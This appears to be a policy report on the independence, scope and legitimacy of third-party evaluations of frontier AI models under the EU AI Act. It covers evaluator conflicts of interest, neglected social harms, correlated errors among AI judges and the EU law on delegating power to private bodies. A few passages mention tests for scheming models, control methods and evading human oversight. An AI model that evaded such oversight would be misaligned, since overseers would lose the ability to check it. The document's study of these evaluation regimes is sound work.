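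The main danger in the first two rows is self-review, in which a group judges work it helped design. If an AI company follows the Code's procedure for assessing weapons risks, and the AI Office's test then reveals a danger the company missed, either the company applied the procedure badly or the procedure is flawed. Even honest people who helped write the procedure will find the first explanation more natural, because authors are generally bad at spotting gaps in their own text. Accounting rules deal with this by barring auditors from checking books they kept themselves.

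Overlap between drafting and testing also has advantages, because someone who drafted a measure knows what it was meant to achieve and can design a test that fits it. The AI Office therefore does not need to exclude drafters from testing, but it should keep them out of the decision on whether their own text works. The obvious place to start is the review of the Code due by the summer of 2027, where the Office could give each chapter to reviewers who neither drafted it nor hold a contract to test against it.

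The last two groups in the table pose a difficulty because they serve both the regulator and the companies. SecureBio has assessed several models before release, most recently GPT-5.6 Sol, while helping to build the AI Office's private tests. This experience improves its tests, but it also makes SecureBio dependent on the goodwill of companies that the Office may one day fine. When Commission officials check an evaluator's recent contracts with AI companies, they will have to decide how much weight to give an unpaid access agreement, which can create as much dependence as a fee.

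### AEF-1 and its gaps

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to define independence in its AEF-1 standard. At the very least, evaluators should be able to put their own questions to the model. They should also have enough time and computing power, and control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results, as Adan and colleagues summarise it. The company under test must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. Evaluators must disclose their conflicts of interest, including particular ones listed in a checklist. METR's investigation at OpenAI met these conditions well on computing power but less well on time and scope.

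Adan and colleagues point out a more basic limitation of the standard. It assesses evaluators who already have access, so it does not address how a group gets or keeps that access. An evaluation could meet every condition even if the evaluators were worried about not being invited back.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest. The checklist covers whether evaluators work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not jobs they recently left or offers they are considering. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also doesn't specifically cover whether an evaluator's donors own shares in the company.

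These gaps have already mattered. One member of the METR team that reviewed Anthropic's risk report in November 2026 was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the team could truthfully answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks anyway. Another METR researcher had left OpenAI before contributing to a report that assessed the company, and the checklist did not show this past employment.

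AEF-1 also treats competitors too leniently. It bars financial control by the company under test, but does not expressly bar control by a rival. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four new assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and the standard would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. American heart associations have a stricter rule for writing medical guidelines, under which an expert with ties to a company that makes a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations affected. AI evaluators could similarly let a colleague with a conflict of interest explain how a system works but not write the conclusions.

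Bak-Coleman goes too far when he calls the evaluations "clearly captured", because his examples show undisclosed or badly managed interests, not distorted results. But most of the fixes he suggests would be easy to make. Questions about the past four years, job offers and donors' investments would add perhaps half a page to the checklist.

A reader who learns from a disclosure that an evaluator was talking to Anthropic about a job still does not know how much to discount the findings. Voluntary disclosure can also put the most candid group at a disadvantage. Bak-Coleman and Gyges both built much of their criticism on facts that METR had published about itself. A regulator could correct this by requiring every evaluator to complete the same disclosure form and checking a sample of the answers.

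### Pooled money and waiting periods

Like Anthropic, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund for evaluators. The leading AI companies would pay into it, and the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, would help start it. Evaluators could still depend on the industry as a whole, particularly if the forum kept a say in who receives money. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* sensibly suggests that no evaluator should rely on one main funder and that companies should not hold seats on evaluators' boards.

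A pooled fund would do little to reduce assessors' dependence on AI companies for access. METR already has plenty of money from other sources, and it still worried about how companies would react to its report. The fund would help smaller groups more, since they might otherwise have to accept fees from the companies they test. Groups that study unreleased models need a legal right of access more than a larger budget.

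Cooling-off periods address staff movement by temporarily barring people from assessing a former employer or joining a company they have assessed. Whether the field is too small for them, as critics usually object, depends on how broad the ban is. Assume that 60 people are qualified to assess advanced models and that 36 of them worked for one of six AI companies in the past four years, six at each. Barring all 36 from every assessment would leave 24 people, while barring them only from assessing their own former employer would leave 54 for any given company. The narrower ban would miss people who left a company on bad terms and now assess one of its rivals, or who still own shares in another company, so evaluators would have to declare those interests as well.

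California's ban on auditors seeking a job with a client during an audit would have covered the METR reviewer's talks with Anthropic, had it applied. A ban lasting a year after the audit would make evaluators harder to recruit, so a regulator that wants one will probably have to pay for it, for example by covering part of an evaluator's salary during the waiting period.

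## What outside evaluators miss and who is left out

An evaluator with no ties to any AI company can still miss a danger that nobody thought to test for. For the EU's weapons tests, one group of contractors helps define the danger, writes the questions, and may also run the test and interpret the scores. Its staff can find a badly worded question by rereading the test, but not a risk they never considered.

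Suppose a company adds a filter that stops its chatbot from producing toxic text. Evaluators count the toxic answers, find fewer and conclude that the model is safer. But the filter may also block harmless messages in African American English, and counting toxic answers would not reveal this. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) lists several papers which found that toxicity filters and safety training harmed racialised users, especially speakers of this dialect. The papers presented these results as AI ethics, so people who test for AI safety could easily miss them.

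### How one list of risks spreads

Most of leading developers' published safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control but none for discrimination, according to Silva. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. The EU's code of practice lists nearly the same default risks and adds harmful manipulation.

Others have since adopted these categories. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the proposal for four assurance levels, uses a list of risks that largely matches company policies and laws such as California's SB 53. It leaves out structural risks, such as economic upheaval, greater vulnerability to power cuts, and people losing skills as they rely on AI. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a public index that should help people without technical training inspect the evidence on AI safety. The index sorts existing tests under the Code's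 four default risks, so it reflects the drafters' choice of risks.

Each of these decisions makes sense, since an auditor should check what the law and the company's own policy require. But a regulator should not assume the lists are complete because they agree, since later authors took their categories from earlier ones.

### Where attention and money go

The EU's testing tender set aside €5.6 million for risks from weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, and €1.2 million for discrimination and other sociotechnical risks. Britain's first published tests, in 2024, covered cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report*.

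Research has shifted in the same direction. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. AI safety grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4%, and in 2025 it narrowly overtook AI ethics, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. This is partly because the coding did not count catastrophic risk as such a harm, so a paper about a weapon that could kill millions might fall outside the 11%. The figures on methods are more informative, with about 1% of safety papers studying people and 0.8% drawing on systems in use, compared with 10.5% and 4.8% of ethics papers.

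Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with dangerous capabilities, biological risk, scheming models or ways to control them. Most of the others examined how models work inside, how to attack them or how to train them to behave. Regulators' weapons tests therefore probably draw more on work from companies, government institutes and a few nonprofits than on academic conferences, which have published little that could be used to check those tests.

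The most popular public tests have a different gap. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six tests with the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code for companies to consider. Of the relevant questions, 61.6% on average concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% its unreliability. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI without human help. However, most of the six were tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the study excluded specialised ones such as SecureBio's. A regulator cannot rely on the popular tests alone, but other tests may cover loss of control.

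Researchers test for social harms mostly after a model's release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. The researchers scored the detail from 0 to 3 on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose their sources, because they searched for third-party papers on these subjects but counted developers' reports even if they covered none of the seven.

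The score for developers' environmental reporting fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Their reporting on bias also declined, though it recovered in the last quarter of the study. A representative of one commercial developer said companies avoid reporting on the environment because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Only 8% of developers' reports covered data and moderation labour, and outsiders could not fill this gap because they do not know whom the companies hire or on what terms.

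Reuel and colleagues excluded reports by METR and the UK institute because the reports covered subjects outside the study, such as biosecurity. The evaluators governments know best therefore do little of the work on social impacts.

A good reply to these comparisons is that tests for catastrophic risks need scarce specialists, some with security clearance, while many universities can test a chatbot for bias. The need is also urgent, because several developers report that their own evaluations no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026). It therefore makes sense for a government to pay for tests that nobody else can run.

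But this does not justify leaving social harms off the list. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in three anonymous rounds in late 2025. Even assuming pragmatic countermeasures, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 above 10% for five risks:

- dangerous capabilities
- weapons and cyber-attacks
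- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- concentration of power

The last three are not among the EU's default risks. Economic harm qualifies easily under the survey's definition, which counts both a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's yearly output, as catastrophic. The percentages are also opinions, not measured frequencies, though they come from people within AI safety. The chair of the EU's scientific panel is a co-author, and many co-authors took part as experts.

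Governments can reasonably spend more on weapons tests if they also use their legal powers to get the facts about labour, energy and bias that university researchers lack. Demanding a company's records costs far less than building a new test.

### When three evaluators make the same mistake

A government may hire several evaluators in the hope that one will catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on how differently they work. Assume that each of three evaluators misses a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time. If they work independently, all three miss it in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of cases. Now assume that half the time they share one method, such as the same set of questions, and succeed or fail together. The chance that all three miss the flaw is then

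0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.027 = 0.1635,

or about 16%, six times as high.

| Change to the three evaluators who share a method half the time | Chance that all miss the flaw |
|---|---|
| No change | 16.4% |
| Add seven more evaluators who share the method in the same way | 15.0% |
| Share the method only a fifth of the time | 8.2% |
| Halve each evaluator's error rate to 15% | 7.7% |
| Add one evaluator who works independently and misses half of all flaws | 8.2% |

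The newcomer in the last row is a worse evaluator than the others, but adding it helps far more than adding seven more evaluators like them. A group of nurses with mediocre testing skills could help in the same way, provided their mistakes are unrelated to those of the other evaluators.

These error rates are invented, but shared errors are common among AI models that mark answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, for instance whether one contradicted the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, which should have happened less than once if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes that a panel is worth as

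n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is 2.18, and no number of similar judges could raise it above about 2.6.

The experiment matters to organisations that use language models in their work, though it does not show how closely the errors of groups such as METR and SecureBio are related. The British institute uses a model to mark answers, and METR used one to read OpenAI's records. Separate teams that choose similar models can inherit the same mistakes. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) accepts that panels of AI judges can be useful, but recommends checking whether the judges have different grounds for their verdicts.

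### Who designs a test and who can run it

People with a different view of the risks also need the means to test for them. The study of evaluation infrastructure by Adan and colleagues examines this along four dimensions:

- **Power:** who decides what to test and how, and who controls the computing, data, funding and model access?
- **Access:** on what terms, and for how long, can evaluators use these resources?
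- **Adequacy:** is the test rigorous, and does it fit the setting it should inform?
- **Independence:** can evaluators choose, run, publish and repeat a test without needing anyone's approval?

The study sorts its twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025 into three groups, according to who held "design authority" (control over a test's content and scoring) and who held "infrastructure authority" (control over the resources).

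| Group | Projects | Who designed the work | Who controlled the resources | Independence of African evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Kenya's part in two joint tests; a medical study by Georgia Tech and Google; a Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound | Outsiders, with a Kenyan share in one joint test | Outsiders | None or minimal; not assessed for the medical studies |
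| Dependent innovation | Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, which test models in African languages; a Kenyan critique of a medical test; a Rwandan review of AI in universities | African teams | Outsiders for the language tests; the other two projects ran no models | Partial for the language tests; limited to analysis for the others |
| Constrained independence | Sunbird AI (Uganda); Lelapa AI and SAfriSenti (South Africa) | African teams | African teams, though Lelapa relied on free Microsoft credits | High; partial for Lelapa |

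Computing was not always the obstacle. The Barcelona team trained its model on a single ordinary graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, but the paper describes no role for them in the design or analysis. Sunbird's study used about 20 hours on high-end processors, which would cost about $60 at an assumed $3 an hour. But IrokoBench's team had to combine five short-term grants and credits.

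The study also examined the three joint tests that the international network of AI safety institutes has published, to find out whether only poor regions face this division of labour. The network ran a pilot in November 2024, tested models in ten languages and on cyber-attacks in February 2025, and tested AI agents in July 2025. The study coded the role of all ten members in each exercise they joined. The pilot report names only the exercise's leaders, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, but the two later reports describe what each member did.

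| Institute | February 2025: languages and cyber-attacks | July 2025: AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the language tests and ran the models | Led the tests on data leaks and fraud and ran the models |
| United Kingdom | Led the cyber tests and ran the models | Led the cyber tests and ran the models |
| Japan | Helped lead the language tests and ran some itself | Marked and analysed answers in Japanese |
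| Australia | Ran its own tests in Mandarin | Ran cyber tests and added measures |
| France | Supplied a cyber test; analysed answers in French | Built new tasks and ran variations of the tests |
| South Korea | Marked and analysed answers in Korean | Ran variations of the tests |
| EU AI Office | Joined the discussions | Ran cyber tests |
| United States | Commented on the cyber analysis | Did not take part |
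| Canada | Marked and analysed answers in Cantonese and Farsi | Analysed answers in Farsi and records of the cyber tests |
| Kenya | Marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili | Built new fraud tasks; analysed answers in Kiswahili |

In every exercise, the leaders also ran the models. Singapore, which led all three, gave its institute $37 million in set-up funding in 2022, according to *The AI Safety Institute Network*, an overview by the think tank CFG. But money does not fully explain who runs models, since Canada, like Kenya, has no recorded runs. In July 2025 the EU AI Office ran cyber tests that others had designed, which is useful practice for a regulator that must one day run its contractors' tests.

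Kenya's role grew between the exercises. In February 2025, its staff marked answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language, while Singapore ran the models and wrote the marking guide. By July, Kenya had built ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. France was the only other member to contribute new tasks without leading part of the exercise. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, and the scoring followed Singapore's guides. Kenya gained more say over the test's content, but the published records do not show that it could repeat the test on a newer model.

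The automated scoring in July was weak. It disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the marking model, and in most risk categories it did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the scoring, though they do not claim that this caused the errors. Their data include a counterexample from February, when the automated marker disagreed with people most often in Japanese, at 18.9%, although Japan had helped lead the exercise.

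The study relies on public documents, which don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles or had no alternative. Reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than that of other members. The twelve projects are the ones the researchers could find and document, not a representative sample. Two of them are Kenya's contributions to joint tests, so the African cases and the network's exercises don't independently confirm the same pattern. Three researchers coded the African cases and resolved disagreements by discussion, but they didn't report how often they disagreed.

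### Hospitals, offices and schools

Even a flawless test of a model shows little about how people will use it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), based on conversations with dozens of evaluators and other experts, compares AI models with medicines. A drug regulator knows fairly well how patients will take a new medicine, but companies can build a general-purpose model into products its testers didn't anticipate. Small changes to a model after testing can also undo its safeguards.

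A hospital might use a model that checks prescriptions and misses 5% of dangerous drug combinations. At first, doctors review every result and catch 80% of the misses, so 1% of the dangerous combinations reach patients. A year later, the doctors are busy, trust the model and review one result in four. Now 4% reach patients, although the model would still earn the same test score.

Records from real use can also expose discrimination. Silva cites a 2019 study of a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. The algorithm estimated need from past spending, which was lower for Black patients than for equally ill white patients. An evaluator might also need to know whether managers in an office act on an AI performance rating without checking it, or whether pupils in a school can still write unaided after a year with a chatbot.

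Nurses, patient groups and medical regulators know how treatment goes wrong on a ward. Trade unions and labour inspectors see how managers use ratings, and teachers know what their pupils could do before chatbots arrived. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted the British testers to work with sector regulators and study products in use.

Academics and civil society groups gave the US AI Safety Institute similar advice in September 2024, asking for anthropologists, linguists and other social scientists to help design evaluations, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024). One of their reasons was security, since testers who do not understand the nuances of a language may miss ways to bypass a model's safeguards in it. Leaving out linguists can therefore weaken weapons tests too.

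Practitioners can improve the marking as well. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, argue that a novice may judge medical advice by its tone or length, while a clinician checks whether it gets the urgency right. They interview experts, turn their reasoning into written standards and adjust an automated marker until it agrees with expert ratings. The approach is promising, but they have so far validated it only on news reporting, and their company, Forum AI, sells such evaluations.

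### Ways to widen the search

A rival team is most useful if it starts from a different method. For a test of medical advice, the AI Office could ask hospital staff to write their own scenarios before they see the contractors' risk model. If the Office had set aside a tenth of its planned €9.08 million for such teams, it could have paid two specialists €150,000 a year each for three years. They could not have repeated every test, but they could have challenged a few important ones.

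Open calls for people to suggest risks cost less. Participants in the American session suggested letting the public help map AI harms, creating common templates for reporting incidents, and perhaps paying civil society groups to respond. The contract led by Technopolis Group includes a system for monitoring risks, which could include these reports. But open calls still favour groups with time to write, and a small office could receive more suggestions than it can read. Incident reports also come too late to prevent a catastrophe that must not happen even once. The Office should therefore ask for possible harms as well as past ones, and explain publicly why it has not tested a frequently suggested risk.

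Local partners can find faults that a distant team would miss. Kenyan researchers, using only public documents, found that OpenAI's medical test, HealthBench, neglected tropical diseases and relied on Western clinical assumptions. For joint tests, Adan and colleagues recommend that each partner lead the testing and scoring for at least one category of harm and have direct access to the models. Partners should also be free to publish separately and keep the tools they helped build. These conditions suit tests of fraud, discrimination and language better than tests of biological weapons risks, where each additional partner increases the risk of a leak.

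Shared public computing would free evaluators from relying on credits that can expire or that a company can withdraw. It should come with multi-year allocations and paid staff, since a team that loses its engineers cannot repeat a test even if it still has the computers. Evaluators also need earlier access to models, which more computing would not provide. None of the five African projects that compared models' abilities recorded access to unreleased models, so their results came too late to influence a release. If the developer agreed, the UK's AI Security Institute could run such a team's questions on a new model before release and send back the scores.

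## Whether rules shaped by outside experts are legitimate

More varied evaluators would find more dangers, but companies and citizens could still ask why they should accept a limit that unelected experts drew up. Political scientists distinguish three grounds on which people can accept a rule as rightful even if they dislike it. Fritz Scharpf described two. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation and from governments that respond to them. Output legitimacy comes from policies that work. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the procedure that connects participation to policy. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge a procedure by whether decision-makers are accountable and whether the process is transparent, inclusive and open to outside groups.

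Scharpf argues that good results can make up for little participation, and that strong participation can make up for poor results. Schmidt and Wood argue that good procedure cannot make up for a lack of either, although bad procedure can discredit both. Publishing every draft and answering every comment therefore does not by itself give an expert group the right to make a political choice.

### Facts and values in a danger threshold

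Consider the threshold at which a model counts as too dangerous to release. In the earlier example of a test for biological weapons, 10% of untrained people completed a harmless stand-in task with internet search alone. Suppose that 20 such people a year seriously try to make a weapon, and that without AI each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The yearly chance that at least one succeeds is about 20 × 1/10,000, or 0.2%. Experts might estimate the effect of AI help like this:

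| Untrained people who complete the stand-in task | Chance of success per real attempt | Yearly chance of a successful attempt | Increase due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (internet search only) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | – |
| 20% | 2 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.2 points |
| 30% | 3 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 0.4 points |
| 40% | 4 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.6 points |

These invented numbers represent factual estimates, which better evidence could correct. But whoever sets the threshold at 30% makes a value judgement that the public should bear an increase of at most 0.4 points in return for the model's benefits.

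Experts' values also affect the estimates. If the experts think the true increase could be three times their best guess, they must choose whether to use that guess or a more cautious estimate. With a limit of 0.4 points, the threshold is 30% under the best guess and about 17% under the cautious estimate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends a margin of safety for such uncertainty. It also warns that capability tests can build in a tolerance for risk without anyone stating it.

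It helps to decide how much risk is acceptable before analysing particular risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a process in which an organisation chooses these criteria at the planning stage. Britain did something similar for nuclear power. After a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, the inspector recommended that the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, publish the level of risk it considered tolerable. It did so in 1988 and revised the document in 1992 after public comment. It set the highest tolerable risk of death for a member of the public, from any large industrial plant, at 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers could then work out whether a design met the limit, and anyone who thought the limit too high knew that the regulator was responsible for it.

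An AI threshold that contractors propose and the European Commission adopts has mixed legitimacy on the three grounds. It has some input legitimacy, because elected legislators gave the Commission its powers, but they never discussed how much additional risk to accept. Output legitimacy is the usual defence of expert rule, but it is close to useless here. If no attack happens, nobody can tell whether the threshold prevented one, and if the threshold keeps a harmless model off the market, nobody sees the benefits that the public lost. The remaining ground is procedure, which Schmidt and Wood consider indispensable where citizens' influence is remote and results are unclear in the short term, as they are here.

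*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates legitimacy as "strained" when a government delegates to non-democratic actors, and as "failing" when private actors exercise quasi-governmental authority without democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected. The contractors' threshold would probably count as strained. A limit that a company sets for itself under the EU's code of practice comes closer to failing, though the AI Office can still reject that limit.

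Even excellent results might not persuade the public that those who set the rules have the right to do so. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) gives the example of social media companies, which let far more people publish but still faced doubts about their right to set rules for speech. Meta created an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions much as a court would. In Abiri's view, such bodies can justify how a company moderates speech but not why the company should hold that power.

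### The Meroni doctrine in EU law

EU law has limited the transfer of public power to private bodies since 1958, when two Italian steel companies, both called Meroni, won their cases at the Court of Justice. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private companies in Brussels manage its scheme to control the price of scrap metal. According to Patrin (2021), in *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*, the Meroni companies complained that nobody had adequately explained how the scheme calculated what they owed.

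The Court annulled the payment orders. The High Authority would have had to give reasons and publish data if it had done the work itself, and it could not escape these duties by delegating. It could delegate "clearly defined executive powers" that judges can review against objective criteria, but not wide discretion to make policy, because that would cause "an actual transfer of responsibility".

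The Court has since become more permissive. In 2014 it let the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, keep its emergency power to restrict short selling, although using that power requires some discretion. Repasi (2014), in *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice*, quotes the Court's finding that the power was "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review". Simoncini (2025), in *Eroding Meroni*, explains that the Court relied partly on the expertise the task required and partly on the modern EU treaties, which let people challenge the acts of EU agencies in court. The treaty argument does not help a nonprofit contractor such as FAR.AI, which is not an EU agency and whose legal position is closer to that of the Brussels companies of 1958.

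Later cases concerned failing banks. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, adopted a plan to sell Banco Popular to a competitor for one euro, and the Commission approved it less than an hour later. Shareholders and creditors complained that the Commission had rubber-stamped the plan. In 2022 the EU's General Court upheld the approval. It accepted that the Commission had largely referred to the Board's reasons, because the Commission had taken part in the Board's work. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the technical and discretionary parts of such a plan are "inextricably linked". Opponents must therefore challenge the Commission's approval and cannot challenge the agency's plan separately.

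In December 2025 the judges allowed the Single Resolution Board to decide alone not to adopt a plan for a failing bank, a ruling the Board welcomed. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest December 2025* (2026), such a decision involves less balancing of interests and imposes no measures on anyone. This reasoning would fit AI badly, because a decision to leave a model on the market imposes nothing on the company but may expose the public to the model's dangers. The Commission should make that decision itself, just as it would decide on a ban.

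The EU's code of practice probably passes the Meroni test, because it is voluntary and the AI Office and the AI Board had to assess it. The Commission can also approve a code under Article 56 of the AI Act (reprinted in Kutterer and Karathanasis). Representatives of the member states would have to vote on the approval under the examination procedure, which would give the experts' text a firmer political basis.

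Simoncini observes that non-binding guidelines from EU agencies gain force when companies must justify any departure from them. AI companies that did not sign the Code face a similar requirement. In 2021 the Court of Justice agreed to review the validity of non-binding guidelines from the European Banking Authority, but it has not decided whether it would review a text by independent experts.

### Private delegation in American law

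The United States has a similar but less strict rule, the private nondelegation doctrine. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry. It called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the companies they would bind. Congress then passed a law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a government agency approved, rejected or changed them. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

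In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the 1940 ruling to a private nonprofit that helps run a federal subsidy for telephone and internet services. The nonprofit estimates the programme's costs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set a charge on telecommunications companies, which was 25.2% of the relevant revenue in early 2022. The challengers objected that the FCC approved the figures almost automatically. The Court held, by six votes to three, that this did not matter because the figures could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". The majority added that frequent agreement can have an innocent explanation, such as the nonprofit sharing its drafts with the agency beforehand.

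An American AI regulator could probably adopt an outside group's threshold unchanged without violating the Constitution. It would still have to explain why it chose that threshold, because administrative law generally requires agencies to keep a record and give reasons for their rules.

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would delegate much more, because its licensed private bodies would face few rules on how they govern. *Carter Coal* may not be an obstacle, since companies would join voluntarily. But people harmed by a certified model would lose some of their rights to sue, and they would not have agreed to that.

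Committees that advise the federal government must also follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Their members' points of view must be fairly balanced. They must announce their meetings, keep minutes and make their papers available. Meetings must normally be open to the public, but a committee may close one to protect classified information or trade secrets. A federal official attends every meeting and can end it. The balance requirement has some force, since in 2020 a federal judge ruled against a presidential commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement.

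The act has a gap for outsourced technical work. In *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), a federal appeals court held that it did not cover an expert panel that a contractor had assembled for the Food and Drug Administration. An agency that appoints ten experts to propose a danger threshold must balance the group and open its meetings, but it may escape both duties if it hires a nonprofit that convenes the same experts. Congress could close this gap by applying the act to any panel whose advice an agency pays for, while keeping the existing exceptions for secrets.

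### Reviewing a proposal or merely signing it

The practical test is whether a public body reviews the experts' proposal and makes the decision itself, or merely signs it. The number of changes officials make is a poor measure of this, for the reason the Supreme Court gave. A quick approval is not conclusive either, since officials who have followed the work for months may need only an hour at the end.

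A written explanation in the regulator's own words is better evidence that it used its own judgment. Simoncini cites the legal scholar Filipe Brito Bastos, who objected to the Banco Popular ruling because when the Commission only refers to another body's reasons, nobody can tell whether it used its own judgment. For the weapons threshold, the AI Office could explain why it accepts an increase of 0.4 points but not 0.6, and which of the contractors' assumptions it changed. It could also ask the contractors for several thresholds with their likely consequences instead of one recommendation, so that officials have to choose. If officials can only repeat the contractors' argument for 30%, they have approved the figure without judging it themselves.

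### The dispute over expert rule-making

Supporters of delegation argue that anyone else would make worse decisions. A minister who knows nothing about virology might set a limit to suit a company that has threatened to leave the country. Ordinary rule-making can also be far too slow for AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of the American air-quality standard for fine particles, where officials took three years to change one number and had to process 700,000 comments. Experts who do not face elections can also defend a costly limit before an accident has made it popular. In the United States, experts inside government are losing their protection from political pressure. In June 2026 the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruled the precedent that had let Congress shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president.

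Opponents reply that knowing virology does not give anyone the right to decide how much danger other people should bear. They can also dispute the claim about speed, since Europe's private standards bodies missed their deadlines so badly that they helped delay the law. And voters who think the threshold is reckless cannot remove experts who are shielded from political pressure, although the Commission can decline to renew the experts' contracts.

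A company can challenge a fine in the EU courts, including the test on which it was based. But members of the public who sue because they think a threshold is too lenient will normally fail, because private parties can challenge an EU decision addressed to someone else only if it concerns them directly and individually. Lawsuits will therefore tend to make thresholds more lenient.

Much of this disagreement disappears if a public body sets the acceptable level of risk and experts estimate which models exceed it. These two tasks can never be fully separated. Simoncini points out that complex technical assessments are not neutral and may require value judgments. Choosing between a best guess and a cautious estimate is one such judgment. But experts can identify the assumptions that depend on values and show how the result changes under different ones.

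Supporters can also fairly reply that politicians often prefer to leave such choices hidden. Few ministers would want to announce on television that they accept an additional 1-in-250 yearly chance of a biological attack, which is what 0.4 points means. Before the AI Act passed, the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that the Act effectively delegated political decisions to standards bodies. Those bodies avoid hard normative choices by keeping their texts general, according to Gornet, who wrote a thesis on AI standards. If nobody with a mandate will choose, an expert panel that states its limit openly is better than a ministry that pretends none exists. But the panel should call its limit provisional and ask legislators to confirm or replace it.

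### How to contest a secret test

Keeping a test's questions secret preserves its usefulness but also makes it hard to prove a regulator wrong. In a recent case on the chemical cyanamide, the applicant had to show that the Commission made a "manifest error" in finding that no safe threshold could be set, and failed. An AI company could hardly meet that standard without seeing the questions its model had answered. Judges can help by obtaining relevant information themselves, as the Court of Justice ruled the General Court should have done with Frontex, the EU's border agency, before deciding a claim about a pushback operation.

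| Method | Who sees the questions | What outsiders can contest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential review | Judges, and lawyers and experts bound to secrecy | The company can dispute its own result | The public learns little, and each case exposes more questions |
| Published summary | Nobody outside the regulator and its contractors | Anyone can dispute the method and the limit | A summary can hide bad questions |
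| Access for accredited researchers | Selected academics under security rules | Scientists can dispute the quality of the test before any lawsuit | Whoever accredits the researchers can exclude critics |

Confidential review protects companies best because they have the money and legal standing to bring a case, while summaries serve everyone else. Where a full explanation is not feasible, Abiri suggests publishing stable principles, briefly explaining important decisions in plain language, and guaranteeing a predictable way to get a decision reconsidered. For AI tests, a summary should at least cover the number of questions, the human baseline, how hard testers tried to bypass safeguards, and the uncertainty in the result.

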